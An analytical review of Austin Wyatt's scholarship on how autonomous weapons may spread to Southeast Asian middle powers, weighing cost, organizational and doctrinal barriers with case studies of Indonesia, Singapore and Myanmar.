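# Austin Wyatt on Southeast Asian military modernization and the autonomous weapons capability gap

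## Wyatt's work and the ideas it rests on

Austin Wyatt is an Australian political scientist who studies how autonomous weapons spread beyond the great powers. These are weapons that can select and engage targets without human intervention. His academic work focuses on Southeast Asia and the members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), a regional body that decides by consensus and avoids interfering in its members' affairs.

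Wyatt's central claim is that autonomous weapons will reach Southeast Asian states sooner than earlier major military innovations did. Aircraft carriers, stealth aircraft and intercontinental missiles cost so much and required such specialized knowledge that only great powers could adopt them early. Smaller states had to side with one of those powers or try to stay neutral. Autonomous weapons use sensors, processors and software that civilian firms already make, and governments have trouble controlling such dual-use technology because others can copy or buy it cheaply. Middle powers such as Indonesia and Singapore, which have regional influence but cannot match the United States or China, could therefore field at least simple versions soon after another state shows that they work. Wyatt expects this to give smaller states more power to resist larger ones, which he calls the levelling effect,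 and to make the region less stable.

### The authors and their publications

The earliest of the main texts, *Closing the capability gap* (Wyatt and Galliott 2020), analysed the spread of drones in Southeast Asia. The journal *Asian Security* published it online in 2018 and in print in 2020. Wyatt and Galliott found that military interest in uncrewed systems (air, sea or ground vehicles with no person aboard) was outpacing a divided international effort to regulate them. They argued that ASEAN had a chance to shape that spread, and that uncrewed aircraft and vessels could make its members safer if regional rules were in place. Jai Galliott had already written a book on the ethics of military robots. He also sat on the panel that reviewed Wyatt's doctoral project at an early stage, and the University of Oxford's notice of the paper lists him as a visiting research fellow.

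Wyatt made the fuller case alone in *Exploring the Disruptive Impact of Lethal Autonomous Weapon System Diffusion*, a 2020 doctoral thesis for the Australian Catholic University. Wyatt asked what happens to regional security when middle powers adopt this technology, using Indonesia and Singapore as test cases. The thesis is more pessimistic than the article. In it, Wyatt hypothesizes that quick adoption by smaller states will unsettle the contest between China and the United States and make conflicts inside the region more likely. The two positions are compatible, since the article's optimism depends on rules that ASEAN had yet to write.

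*The Disruptive Impact of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Diffusion* (Wyatt, 2022) is a book version of the thesis, with nearly the same chapters. Its subtitle, *Modern Melians and the Dawn of Robotic Warriors*, refers to the people of Melos, a small island that Athens ordered to submit during the Peloponnesian War. In Thucydides' history, the Melians stand for weak states that must obey strong ones, and Wyatt asks whether cheap autonomous weapons would have given them another choice.

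Wyatt held research posts at the Australian Catholic University and UNSW Canberra before joining the Australian branch of RAND, an American research organization, in 2022, according to the Australian Army Research Centre's profile, *Austin Wyatt*. Most of the titles on RAND's *Austin Wyatt* page concern defence budgeting, cooperation on military AI between the United States, Britain and Australia, and what slows armed forces in adopting robotic systems. The thesis uses technical evidence only up to mid-2019, so any test of its forecasts has to use later events.

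### Why the region was modernizing its forces

Southeast Asian governments were rearming well before autonomous weapons became a practical option, and for largely unrelated reasons. Wyatt begins with disputed waters. China presses territorial claims in the South China Sea, and Indonesian authorities have repeatedly clashed with Chinese fishing fleets near the Natuna Islands. Those clashes grew into standoffs between government vessels, and Indonesia set up a regional military command in the area. Neighbours also distrust one another, and a quarrel between Malaysia and Singapore over waters near Tuas flared up again in January 2019. In this setting, the steps one state takes to protect itself make its neighbours feel less safe, so they arm as well. International relations scholars call this pattern the security dilemma.

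Much of the danger comes from non-state groups. Piracy, terrorism, human trafficking and drug smuggling are widespread in the region, and Indonesia and the Philippines have both fought insurgencies. Wyatt reports that Indonesia and Singapore considered such threats a greater risk than direct attack by another country. This affects the equipment they want, because a drone that can watch a strait for many hours, with operators on the ground working in shifts, is better suited to countering smuggling than a fighter jet.

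Old equipment and industrial ambition added to the demand. Many of the region's air forces were flying aircraft acquired in the 1970s and 1980s. Indonesia, wary of another arms embargo, wanted its own arms factories and the export income and prestige they can bring. Singapore has long relied on better technology to offset its small, ageing population. Great-power rivalry underlay all this, because many ASEAN members depend on China for trade and on the United States for security, and find it harder each year to keep both relationships.

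Military spending in Southeast Asia has kept growing. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026) estimates that it reached $67.1 billion in 2025, which is 15 per cent more than in 2024 and 43 per cent more than in 2016 after inflation. Singapore spent $17.4 billion, Indonesia $15.0 billion and Viet Nam $10.5 billion, together nearly two thirds of the total. Indonesia's budget rose by 28 per cent in one year.

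These increases look less dramatic relative to the size of each country's economy. Between 2016 and 2025, military spending grew by 40 per cent in Singapore and 49 per cent in Viet Nam, but its share of gross domestic product (GDP) fell slightly in both. Economic growth, more than a decision to prioritise defence, seems to have paid for the new equipment in those two countries. Indonesia's share rose, but only from 0.8 to 1.0 per cent. Regional averages vary with the countries and methods that analysts choose. International Institute for Strategic Studies figures, reported in Arab News' *Asia boosts weapons buys, Gulf states make inroads as security outlook darkens* (2025), give an average of 1.5 per cent of GDP for 2024, while Miguel Alberto Gomez, a researcher in Singapore, puts it at 2 to 3 per cent in his guest column for the Centre on Asia and Globalisation's *ASEAN Bulletin Issue 5*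 (2025).

Outside pressure may push budgets higher. In 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth urged Asian allies to spend 3.5 per cent of GDP on defence. Even Singapore spends only 3.0 per cent. Asialink's *Pete Hegseth's dangerous call to arms in Asia* (2026) criticized the demand as likely to feed a regional build-up.

### Degrees of autonomy

Whether autonomous weapons have already spread depends heavily on which weapons count as autonomous. Wyatt treats autonomy as a matter of degree and looks at a weapon's "critical functions", the steps by which it finds, selects, tracks and attacks a target. A person controls all of these steps in a remotely operated weapon, such as the American Predator drone.

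Wyatt uses "semi-autonomous" for a weapon that can patrol and engage certain kinds of target by itself, but only after a human has activated it and within preset limits. His example is an American guard robot, the MDARS-E, which could patrol a fenced site, warn an intruder to turn back and fire pepper balls while it called for human guards. Supervised weapons have more autonomy, selecting and attacking targets unless a person steps in to stop them. Many warships carry guns of this type against incoming missiles because a human could not approve each shot quickly enough.

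Wyatt, as in the article with Galliott, defines a fully autonomous weapon as one that analyses its surroundings and decides whether to fire without human supervision or guidance. The UN talks use the term "lethal autonomous weapon systems", or LAWS, but states have not agreed on what it means. China's 2018 definition covers only weapons that nobody can switch off once they are running and that kill regardless of circumstances. Wyatt objects that hardly any state would want such weapons, so a ban using that definition would cover almost nothing under development.

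When Wyatt wrote, no state had publicly acknowledged using a fully autonomous weapon. He therefore studies the whole range of systems, including cheap copies and partly autonomous derivatives, reasoning that a smaller state or an armed group may not need the most advanced version. This is sensible, but it means that much of his evidence of rapid spread comes from remotely operated aircraft, which more than 80 states had acquired. A state that can buy and fly a drone may still be unable to trust one to choose targets. He also assumes that export controls like those on nuclear weapons will be absent or ineffective, and that producers will sell complete autonomous systems to friendly governments. Both assumptions favour early adoption, so if either is wrong, adoption may come later than he predicts.

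### Why some innovations spread faster than others

Wyatt explains how weapons spread using adoption-capacity theory, which the American political scientist Michael Horowitz set out in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). According to the theory, a state that wants to adopt a new way of fighting needs the money to build or buy the technology and an organization able to change its recruitment, training and operations to suit. An innovation that requires a lot of money or organizational change spreads slowly and tends to favour countries that are already strong.

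This cost covers everything a state must mobilize to adopt the innovation, not just the price of one weapon, and it falls when civilian industry has already paid for part of the work. On the organizational side, Horowitz looks at how an armed force defines its main task, how much it spends on experiments, and how old it is, since old institutions tend to resist change.

Aircraft carriers have high financial and organizational barriers to adoption. A navy needs the ship, the aircraft and the escorts, and then has to learn a new form of war at sea, so few navies have managed it. Cyber weapons are near the low end of the scale, and many states and private groups adopted them quickly. Wyatt expects autonomous weapons to follow the cyber pattern, though more slowly. He estimates that the financial barrier is low for a state that copies others. He rates the organizational barrier as low if the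 state only imitates parts of what the pioneer does, and medium if it wants to develop its own uses. The first developers face much higher costs.

Critics have questioned how Horowitz measures flexibility. In an exchange on H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued that age is a poor measure of how readily an organization changes and that size would be a better one. Their dispute concerned terrorist groups rather than armies, but Wyatt keeps age among his own measures, so the objection also applies to that part of his assessment. Other reviewers objected that the theory neglects culture and domestic politics. Wyatt adjusts the theory on this point, drawing on work by Emily Goldman and Richard Andres on how a society's attitudes and a military's doctrine affect what it adopts.

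### The four stages and five variables

Wyatt divides the life of a disruptive weapon into four stages. In the first, which he calls "Foreshock", a precursor appears, spreads and becomes ordinary, and officers and officials learn from it what to expect from its successor. For autonomous weapons, the main precursor is the armed drone, which the United States first used for a lethal missile strike in October 2001.

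In the innovation stage, inventors produce the new technology and armed forces work out how to fight with it. Wyatt insists that the stage requires both, and uses the tank as his example. Britain was the first to use modern tanks, in the First World War, but Germany combined them with aircraft, radios and supply columns in the 1930s and showed the result in 1939.

Such a showing is a demonstration point, the moment when a new kind of weapon visibly works and other states must respond. It opens the response stage, in which a state can adopt the weapon, develop a counter to it, ally with others against the state that has it, side with that state, or declare itself neutral. Small states could not afford to adopt earlier innovations, so they had only some of these options. Wyatt's framework differs from older accounts because it allows for early adoption by smaller states. The impact stage follows,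 with further development of the weapon, regional instability and perhaps a new balance of power.

To judge how a particular state would respond, Wyatt assesses five variables, and he later uses them to rate Indonesia and Singapore.

| Variable | What Wyatt examines |
|---|---|
| Threats | Which dangers, from states or from armed groups, shape plans and purchases |
| Resources | Military spending, the domestic arms industry and access to foreign suppliers |
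| Organization | The military's main tasks, its investment in experiments and its age |
| Domestic acceptance | Whether the public and political leaders would oppose the weapons |
| Ways of using the weapon | Ability to develop suitable doctrine and training, or to copy them |

The evidence is uneven across the five. Spending figures exist, but Singapore's official ones were so sparse that Wyatt had to add commercial data. For domestic acceptance, he found no polls of Indonesians or Singaporeans on autonomous weapons, so he inferred their views from attitudes to American drone strikes, rules for civilian drones and statements by ministers. More fundamentally, scholars built these theories on innovations whose history was already complete, but Wyatt applies them to one that had not reached its demonstration point. He acknowledges this and uses the spread of remotely operated vehicles as a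 substitute benchmark.

### Three capability gaps

A capability gap is the difference between what two armed forces can do, and Wyatt's argument involves gaps between three pairs of opponents. The widest is between Southeast Asian states and the great powers. According to SIPRI, the United States spent $954 billion on its military in 2025, about fourteen times as much as all of Southeast Asia, and China spent an estimated $336 billion, or five times the region's total. Wyatt sees Indonesia and Singapore as possible "fast followers" and does not expect them to compete with the great powers as pioneers. Fast followers are states that adopt a technology soon after someone else has borne the cost of going first.

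ASEAN members also differ greatly from one another. Singapore's output per person was thirteen times the regional average when Wyatt wrote. Several members had surveillance drones by then, but only Myanmar had adopted armed ones, and Brunei's forces had no drones. If the richer members adopt autonomous weapons first, they may narrow China's military lead while pulling further ahead of their neighbours, who would then have a new reason to arm.

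Governments have so far been much better equipped than the insurgents, pirates and traffickers they fight. Wyatt returned to this imbalance in a separate article, *A Southeast Asian perspective on the impact of increasingly Autonomous systems* (2021). According to the thesis, most of the expense of an autonomous weapon goes into making it reliable, safe and accurate. An armed group that cares little about hitting the wrong people can skip much of that expense, and a crude version may be good enough. The history of drones gives some support to this worry. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, was flying Iranian surveillance drones less than two years after the first American drone strike, and by 2018 both armies and armed groups were using ordinary commercial drones in Syria, Iraq, Afghanistan and eastern Ukraine.

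## Whether cheaper autonomous systems narrow the gap with great powers

The argument that autonomous weapons could narrow the gap with great powers starts from their new component, the software that interprets data from civilian sensors. Wyatt treats the rest of the machine as secondary because its guns and missiles usually come from existing crewed vehicles. For example, South Korea's Super Aegis II, an automated sentry gun, uses a standard 12.7 mm machine gun.

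Software is also harder to keep from other states than hardware. Wyatt contrasts North Korea's long-range missiles with its drones. Sanctions can restrict its supply of missile parts and high-grade fuel, but other governments can do little to stop it from stealing self-driving car code and adapting it for an armed vehicle. Limits on the sale of finished drones have worked poorly too. The United States long restricted exports of armed drones, and China and Israel took much of the market. By the end of 2017, ten states, including Myanmar, had acquired armed drones from China. *Proliferated Drones*, a series from the Washington think tank CNAS, also concluded that the restrictions hurt American firms without stopping the spread of drones.

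A state that waits also saves money. It can see which designs fail, copy the tactics that work and use components that someone else paid to develop. Wyatt sees this as a weakness in the American "Third Offset Strategy", a plan to stay ahead of rival militaries through artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomous systems. If that technology spreads easily, the United States may spend heavily on a lead that others can match for much less.

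A small state that could not win a war against a great power can still deter coercion by making the harm to the great power outweigh the gain. Singaporeans express this idea with the image of a "poisonous shrimp". Singapore's navy could not defeat China's, but Wyatt suggests that it could threaten China's sea trade with swarms of cheap armed submarines, or with mines that attack only Chinese warships. He also lists milder measures, such as delaying customs approval or giving the United States data on Chinese naval movements. Some of these require no autonomous weapons. Much of Singapore's leverage comes from its position beside a major shipping route, and the new weapons would add to that leverage. Wyatt expects states with this kind of leverage to depend less on American protection and to find it easier to stay neutral.

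### What the Melian analogy supports

Wyatt's "modern Melians" are small states that could now resist. To support the image, Wyatt claims in the thesis that the Athenian siege of Melos reached a stalemate and that Athens eventually sought terms, citing a 2006 article by the security scholars Tarak Barkawi and Mark Laffey. But according to Thucydides, Athens sent reinforcements, some people inside the city betrayed it, and the Melians surrendered unconditionally. The Athenians killed the adult men, sold the women and children into slavery and settled the island with their own colonists.

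The argument that coercion strains a great power's resources does not depend on the example of Melos. A siege ties up ships and soldiers that a great power may need against its main rival, which gives it a reason to offer smaller states inducements as well as threats. But what happened at Melos shows the limits of this reasoning. In Thucydides' account, the Athenians wanted to subdue Melos partly because leaving a small island independent would make them look weak to their other subjects. A great power with that motive may commit far more to a siege than the territory is worth. The Melians were also counting on Spartan help, which never came.

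Wyatt cites Horowitz's example of Belgium in 1940, which could not have escaped defeat by Germany even with a perfect response to German methods of war. Cheap weapons can increase an attacker's losses, but whether those losses are enough to deter an attack depends on how much the attacker wants to win.

### What the cost comparisons show

Crewed aircraft have become so expensive that even rich countries find alternatives attractive. Wyatt notes that the F-35 fighter took 27.5 per cent of the Australian military's capital spending in 2018–19. The most striking price comparisons are between small commercial drones and large military ones. A buyer might get 5,000 commercial drones for the price of one American MQ-9 Reaper.

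A ratio like that shows how little it now costs to own some kind of drone. A poor army or an armed group can fly a camera drone and afford to replace it if it is lost. The ratio does not measure the capability gap between that army and the United States, because a cheap drone and a Reaper do different jobs. A Reaper carries missiles and can fly for many hours, far from its operators. Wyatt writes that "no serious comparison" is possible between commercial and military models.

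The purchase price also excludes the cost of the people who process the information a drone collects. According to the thesis, the US Air Force needed 83 people to process the information from one Reaper flight, and by 2012 it had a backlog of more than 400,000 hours of footage. Software that can interpret video should reduce the number of people needed, which supports Wyatt's case, but a small state with thousands of drones would still have to organize the information they collect.

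Wyatt gives a more precise example from maritime patrol. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a Canberra think tank, compared the MQ-4C Triton, a large uncrewed surveillance aircraft, with the crewed P-8A Poseidon. For each dollar of operating cost, the Triton covered almost ten square kilometres more than the Poseidon.

The comparison suggests that uncrewed aircraft can monitor large areas of sea more cheaply once a country owns them. But it leaves out the purchase price, and the Triton is a sophisticated American aircraft that few Southeast Asian states could easily afford. The Triton also cannot replace the Poseidon, which hunts submarines and carries weapons as well. Australia chose the unarmed Triton to supplement its Poseidons.

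The Wave Glider, a small uncrewed craft with cameras and sonar, is a better example of a cheap system. Wyatt reports that it can patrol a stretch of ocean for up to a year at a fraction of the cost of a crewed patrol boat. This would be useful against smugglers and pirates, although someone would still have to send a boat to stop them. All of these examples mainly concern surveillance, so they give good reason to think that smaller states will be able to see more of their own waters, but much less evidence about weapons that could hurt a great power.

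### What stays expensive

Joshua Goldfarb, a US Air Force officer, makes a similar objection in his review of Wyatt's book. He accepts that the autonomous part of a weapon may be cheap but points out that it has to be built into a larger system. Long-range aircraft and ships, hypersonic weapons and space systems remain costly, and are the systems most likely to affect security across Southeast Asia. Wyatt opens the book with an automated gun for short-range defence. Goldfarb agrees that such guns are useful to middle powers, but their effect is local.

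Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli had already made a broader version of this argument in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016). They argued that making advanced weapons takes laboratories, test facilities and experience that a country cannot easily borrow from other industries, and that using the weapons well takes suitable organizations and infrastructure. They tested this on surveillance drones, uncrewed combat aircraft and loitering munitions, which can circle an area before diving onto a target. Even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to produce or adopt them.

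Gilli and Gilli (2016), in *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare?*, use an example from the 2003 Iraq War to show how drones depend on infrastructure. The American Global Hawk flew only 3 per cent of surveillance missions but helped to find and destroy 40 per cent of Iraq's tanks, because satellites carried its images to command centres, which passed the information to fighter jets. A country that owned only the drone could have photographed the tanks but not destroyed them. Gilli and Gilli estimate that a single high-end drone also needs 300 to 600 skilled people on the ground.

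Countries outside the top rank learned to make useful drones sooner than Gilli and Gilli expected. In *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (The Diplomat, 2016), they doubted the quality of Turkish and Iranian drones and noted that Turkey had not managed to build its own version of the Predator. Within a few years, Turkish drones were prominent in wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, and Russia was using Iran's Shahed-136 in Ukraine.

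It is less clear that these drones cancelled the advantages of stronger forces. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) examined the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh and concluded that the drones had not. They were vulnerable to jamming and air defences, and they depended on trained people and expensive supporting equipment. An outside power could restore the balance by giving the losing side air defences, jammers and specialists. This research concentrated on drones weighing more than 600 kilograms and appeared early in Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine, so it is a weaker guide to small, disposable drones.

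Low prices also help the great powers, which can buy cheap systems in far greater numbers. Wyatt and Galliott (2021), in *Toward a Trusted Autonomous Systems Offset Strategy*, report that the US Department of Defense allocated $9.6 billion to uncrewed and autonomous systems in 2019, about 446 times what the Australian government invested in AI that year. The ratio exaggerates the imbalance because it compares a broad military programme with a narrower category of spending, but the American figure was still larger than Indonesia's entire defence budget at the time. If both sides bought as many drones as they could afford, the gap would remain.

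Wyatt and Galliott therefore recommend that Australia, as a middle power, use autonomous systems as an offset that deters stronger rivals and protects its position in the region, whereas the United States, as a great power, wants one that secures its dominance. They warn that Australia has limited time to act, because its neighbours are becoming better able to adopt the same technology. Any offset built on cheap systems has this problem, since if Australia can copy them easily, so can the states over which it has long held a technological edge. Wyatt repeated the point when UNSW publicized the book, and also acknowledged that the underlying technologies "remain expensive".

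### Australia's trouble with adoption at scale

Some of the best evidence for the sceptics comes from Wyatt's later work for the Australian Army. In *Understanding How to Scale and Accelerate the Adoption of Robotic and Autonomous Systems*, Wyatt, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) asked why no state was known to have fielded autonomous robotic weapons on a large scale. They compared Australia, the United States, China, South Korea, Britain, Israel and Singapore.

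Lack of money could not be the whole explanation, since the United States and China had spent billions without reaching that point. Armed forces also struggled to test machines whose behaviour is hard to predict, find trained staff and overcome their own aversion to risk, and they had legal and ethical standards to meet. Small uncrewed systems could do some jobs more cheaply than crewed ones, but protecting them against hacking and jamming made each one more complex and expensive.

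In 2005 and 2006, Australian troops on operations needed aerial surveillance, and the military acquired two types of small drone, each in about a year or less. Later, the air force sent people to the United States to train for a version of the Reaper. The government obtained American export approval but never bought the aircraft. Wyatt and colleagues conclude that the needs of soldiers in the field were the most effective driver of rapid adoption. They suggest that realistic exercises might create similar pressure in peacetime.

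Slow adoption seems to have persisted in Australia. Laird (2025), in *Dr. Marcus Hellyer on Breaking the Autonomous Systems Defence Employment Barrier*, reports the defence analyst's complaint that Australian forces still treated autonomous systems as experiments despite a budget of 59 billion Australian dollars. Hellyer mostly blamed military culture. In December 2025, ASPI's *Aligning for advantage* (2025) was still calling for rapid acquisition at scale. Australia's military has been slow to adopt these systems even though it is much richer than any in Southeast Asia, so low prices alone are unlikely to make adoption fast elsewhere.

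The 2024 research supports one part of Wyatt's original argument. Training an AI system for the first time is expensive, but copying it takes far fewer resources. Wyatt and colleagues considered Singapore well placed to be a fast follower, though they did not expect it to field such systems until others had succeeded. Its progress would then depend on richer states solving their problems first. The comparison is rough because the ratings rest on the researchers' judgement of public sources and don't account for how ambitious each country's plans are. A state that wants a simple weapon may face lower barriers than the ratings imply.

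### What counts as successful adoption

Wyatt's reply to the infrastructure objection relies on this difference in ambition. In the thesis, Wyatt concedes that only the United States can support major uncrewed campaigns at intercontinental range, and does not expect Indonesia, Singapore or Malaysia to build the networks for them. These states do not need such networks, because their main tasks are closer to home and they have a clearer idea of their likely opponents. Wyatt's example is the Taranis, a British experimental combat drone. Its long-range strike capability might suit Britain, but Indonesia could address its own security problems with cheaper aircraft.

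This argument is persuasive for harbours, coasts and narrow straits, but less so for the open waters of the South China Sea, where a defender may have to find moving ships at long range and guide weapons to them. Wyatt suggests that the United States could help its partners with command and control in wartime. That might work, but the partners would then need American networks to use their weapons, so they would not gain much independence from Washington.

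Much of the dispute is over what counts as successful adoption. Wyatt thinks counting only fully autonomous weapons in direct combat is too narrow, because a middle power can add limited autonomous functions to its forces over time. The critics judge success by more demanding outcomes.

| Source | Standard of success | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Wyatt | Useful autonomous functions in existing forces, suited to regional needs | Within reach of Singapore and, to a lesser extent, Indonesia |
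| Wyatt and colleagues | Large-scale use of robotic weapons that can act independently | No documented case by 2024 |
| Gilli and Gilli | Drones effective enough to change the distribution of military power | Beyond most states |

Wyatt's standard makes sense for predicting how early these systems will spread. *Assessing Autonomous Weapons as a Proliferation Risk*, from the British defence institute RUSI, likewise distinguishes between "minimum viable" weapons, off-the-shelf military models and "boutique" ones. A middle power could plausibly obtain simple or ready-made weapons but not the most sophisticated ones.

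To deter China, a state needs enough weapons to do serious damage, and those weapons must be able to survive jamming and air defences. Indonesia could therefore adopt autonomous systems early, as Wyatt predicts, and still barely narrow the gap between its forces and China's.

### Cheap drones as a deterrent to China

Recent wars have made the argument for levelling more concrete. The Strategist's *Strike missiles and cheap drones* (2026), published by ASPI, recommends that Southeast Asian states buy mobile missile launchers, air defences and large numbers of cheap drones. The drones would force China to use up its limited interceptor missiles. Strike missiles could then hit the radars, communications sites and surveillance aircraft that its forces need to fight together. Iran combined drones and missiles in a similar way against American bases in the Gulf in 2026.

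According to the article, an Iranian Shahed-136 costs $20,000 to $50,000, while the interceptors used by Israel and the Gulf states cost $3 million to $12 million each, or 60 to 600 times as much. This is stronger evidence than the comparison with a Reaper because it compares the price of a weapon with the price of what is used to stop it.

But the advantage may not last. Global Security Review's *The New Economics of War* (2026) uses the example of Ukraine to argue that armed forces should counter cheap threats with cheap defences. If China does so, its cost per interception will fall far below the Gulf figures. An essay from the Hoover Institution warns that defences against drones are spreading as quickly as the drones themselves, and that relying on foreign suppliers is also a weakness. The warning about suppliers is especially relevant here because the Chinese company DJI made most of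 the civilian drones that Wyatt found in recent wars. China could also use its own cheap drones to attack its neighbours' launchers and airfields.

Success with cheap drones does not prove that autonomous weapons work. Wyatt and colleagues regarded the Shahed-136 and similar weapons in Ukraine as, at best, extensions of methods already two decades old. Kunertova found in *Embracing Drone Diversity* that militaries still made limited use of AI on the battlefield, while commercial technology had made large numbers of drones affordable. So far, the savings have come mainly from simple, mass-produced hardware.

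The proposal in The Strategist also depends on expensive equipment, including strike missiles and surface-to-air missiles. According to the proposal, Southeast Asian states largely lack the surveillance needed to find targets and would have to buy many more drones to do so. Their armies, which dominate military policy and have long concentrated on internal threats, would need to prepare for external ones and learn to fight alongside the other services.

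## What Indonesia, Singapore and their neighbours can adopt

Southeast Asian states differ greatly in how readily they can change their armed forces. Wyatt compared Indonesia and Singapore to find out what middle powers could manage. The two countries have the region's largest military budgets but little else in common. Indonesia is an archipelago of more than 260 million people, and its army concentrates on internal security. Singapore is a rich city-state with a small population and no room to retreat.

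Wyatt compared Indonesia and Singapore qualitatively, grading each on his five adoption variables using budgets, policy papers, procurement records and earlier research up to mid-2019. The two states faced similar threats and were wary of each other, but they differed much more in their ability to respond.

| What Wyatt assessed | Indonesia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| State finances | Medium | Medium |
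| Domestic arms industry | Low | High |
| Access to foreign arms | Medium | Medium |
| Investment in experiments | Low | High |
| Main military task | Internal security, with the army dominant | Deterrence and regional security, based on a technical edge |
| Institutional history | Little experience of war between states; weak civilian influence | Hierarchical, but with three major reorganizations |
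| Domestic acceptance | Expected | Expected |
| Ways of using the weapon | Absorbs foreign equipment, but has rarely adapted foreign doctrine | Has often adapted foreign doctrine, especially American |

These grades are one scholar's judgement, and some are coarse. Wyatt rates both countries "medium" for finances, although Singapore was spending 3 to 4 per cent of its GDP on defence and Indonesia only 0.8 per cent. In grading domestic acceptance, he gave more weight to the Indonesian government's support for drones and the lack of visible protest against them than to a 2014 Pew survey in which 74 per cent of Indonesians opposed American drone strikes. People may object to foreign strikes and still accept their own country's drones, so the survey is weak evidence either way.

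The choice of countries also limits the test. Indonesia and Singapore had the most to spend of the ASEAN members, so even if both can adopt autonomous systems, poorer members may not be able to. Wyatt accepts that some members could not field a fully autonomous weapon and might do better with a cheaper response.

### Why Indonesia scored lower

Indonesia has the largest economy in Southeast Asia but has spent little of its wealth on new military technology. In 2013 the government pledged to raise defence spending to 1.5 per cent of GDP, but it had not done so by 2025. Personnel took about 44 per cent of the defence budget in 2010. Research, development and procurement together received 15.9 per cent in 2018, or about $1.16 billion.

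Wyatt also found that Indonesia's civilian leaders and its army had different priorities. Two successive presidents promoted plans for a stronger navy and air force that could project power at sea. The army continued to prepare for internal unrest and, in case of invasion, for a guerrilla campaign in the outer islands that would buy time to defend Java. For these purposes, Wyatt thought Indonesia would benefit most from harbour patrol craft, long-endurance surveillance and small weapons such as the American Switchblade loitering munition.

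In 2016 the head of PT Pindad, a state-owned arms maker, estimated that Indonesian industry needed another five to ten years to produce globally competitive advanced systems. But in late 2018 a small Indonesian company and the defence ministry's research agency demonstrated a sentry gun that apparently could operate under human supervision. The prototype is some evidence that Indonesia can copy other countries' designs, as a fast follower must, but not that it can manufacture such guns in quantity or that its soldiers would know how to use them.

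Buying weapons abroad can also be difficult. Britain and the United States once restricted arms sales to Indonesia over human rights. Indonesia has since bought from many suppliers, and the three largest provided only 45 per cent of its arms imports between 2013 and 2017. It also requires sellers to transfer technology in large deals, and Wyatt warned that this requirement could prevent it from buying autonomous weapons if producers guard their technology closely.

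### Singapore's head start and its restraint

Singapore's main advantage was a set of institutions designed to find and absorb new technology. A government directorate formed in 2013 received 1 per cent of the defence budget in its first year to challenge the military's existing ideas. The state-owned company ST Engineering, which sold $1.68 billion of arms in 2017, could upgrade foreign equipment and build small drones. Singapore's civilian leaders firmly controlled the armed forces and shared their interest in technology.

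By 2019 Singapore had Israeli Heron and Hermes surveillance drones and Protector uncrewed patrol boats. It had also deployed three uncrewed watchtowers that cut the number of guards needed by a third. It planned to have warships by about 2030 that could serve as motherships for uncrewed craft.

The most autonomous weapon in the Singapore case study is the Stinger, a small drone with a light machine gun. An ST Engineering subsidiary announced in 2018 that it was developing the drone. A soldier would mark the targets, and the drone would then attack them automatically. The Stinger would be semi-autonomous by Wyatt's definition because a person would choose the targets.

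Wyatt identified two reasons why Singapore might adopt less than it could. Its careful, top-down procurement suits gradual improvements better than radical changes. It has also long avoided weapons that its neighbours might find threatening, and Wyatt gave this as the reason it has no armed long-range drones. He thought it could arm its existing drones quickly in a crisis.

### The responses Wyatt expected

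Wyatt applied the five responses in his framework to each state: adopting autonomous weapons, countering them, balancing against the country that has them, siding with that country or staying neutral. He expected a middle power to adopt only simpler systems, mostly under human supervision, for jobs such as patrol and surveillance. It could counter autonomous weapons with remotely operated drones or cyber attacks, which cost less. Siding with an early adopter would bring protection and easier access to its technology, while neutrality would let a state wait until the technology matured.

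Wyatt advised Indonesia and Singapore against siding with a great power. China was the largest trading partner of both, while Singapore relied on the United States for most of its imported weapons and Indonesia bought some of its aircraft there. Openly aligning with China would also increase Singapore's tensions with Indonesia and Malaysia, because most Singaporean citizens are ethnically Chinese.

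For Indonesia, Wyatt recommended limited adoption of autonomous systems, neutrality and a balancing group, either within ASEAN or with other developing countries. This would give its armed forces time to finish modernizing. Wyatt thought Singapore could do more and should develop, copy and buy a selection of autonomous systems while staying neutral and continuing to cooperate with its neighbours against piracy and terrorism.

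These recommendations are realistic, partly because both governments were already following similar policies. They are also hard to prove wrong, because each combines several options and almost any policy short of an alliance with Washington or Beijing would fit. Wyatt's forecast about the gap between Singapore and its neighbours is easier to test.

### Whether Singapore can stay ahead

Wyatt expected Singapore's technical edge over its neighbours to be temporary. For decades Singapore had outspent them and bought equipment they could not easily get. But Indonesia's economy was growing faster, and when Wyatt wrote, a 21 per cent increase would have lifted its defence budget above Singapore's. The civilian technology behind autonomous systems was also becoming cheaper and better. Each time Singapore moved ahead, its neighbours would be able to catch up sooner, and Singapore would have to innovate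 again.

Spending has moved only slightly in the direction Wyatt expected. By SIPRI's estimates for 2025, Indonesia would still have needed to spend 16 per cent more to match Singapore, even after its large increase that year, and Singapore's budget had grown too. Even equal budgets would not produce equal forces, because Indonesia has a much larger army to pay and less experience in turning new equipment into new ways of fighting.

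Richer members may also pull further ahead, but in the early spread of armed drones in the region, a government's enemies and its willingness to use force evidently mattered more than its income. Myanmar, the only member with armed drones in Wyatt's 2019 count, was one of the poorest, while wealthy Brunei had none and Singapore chose to hold back.

Myanmar shows how an early lead in armed drones can change hands. Wyatt identified the military's armed drones as Chinese CH-4s, whereas Fulcrum, a commentary site run by a Singapore research institute, identifies them as the smaller CH-3A. The air force reportedly made its first drone attack in 2020, against an ethnic armed group. After the 2021 coup, resistance fighters built their own fleets of cheap drones. Since then, the monitoring group ACLED has recorded more than 2,100 drone strikes by resistance groups at over 600 locations, according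 to the London School of Economics (LSE 2026).

Weigand, in *Drone warfare and technological change in Myanmar*, reports that the resistance started ahead but fell behind as the military acquired more advanced drones using Russian and Chinese technology. The comparison is loose because this was a civil war, not a contest between ASEAN members. But it suggests that cheap technology can help the weaker side at first, and that the better-funded side can still end up ahead once it adapts. Singapore could likewise end up ahead if its neighbours were the first to make heavy use of cheap drones.

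### What the region had acquired by late 2026

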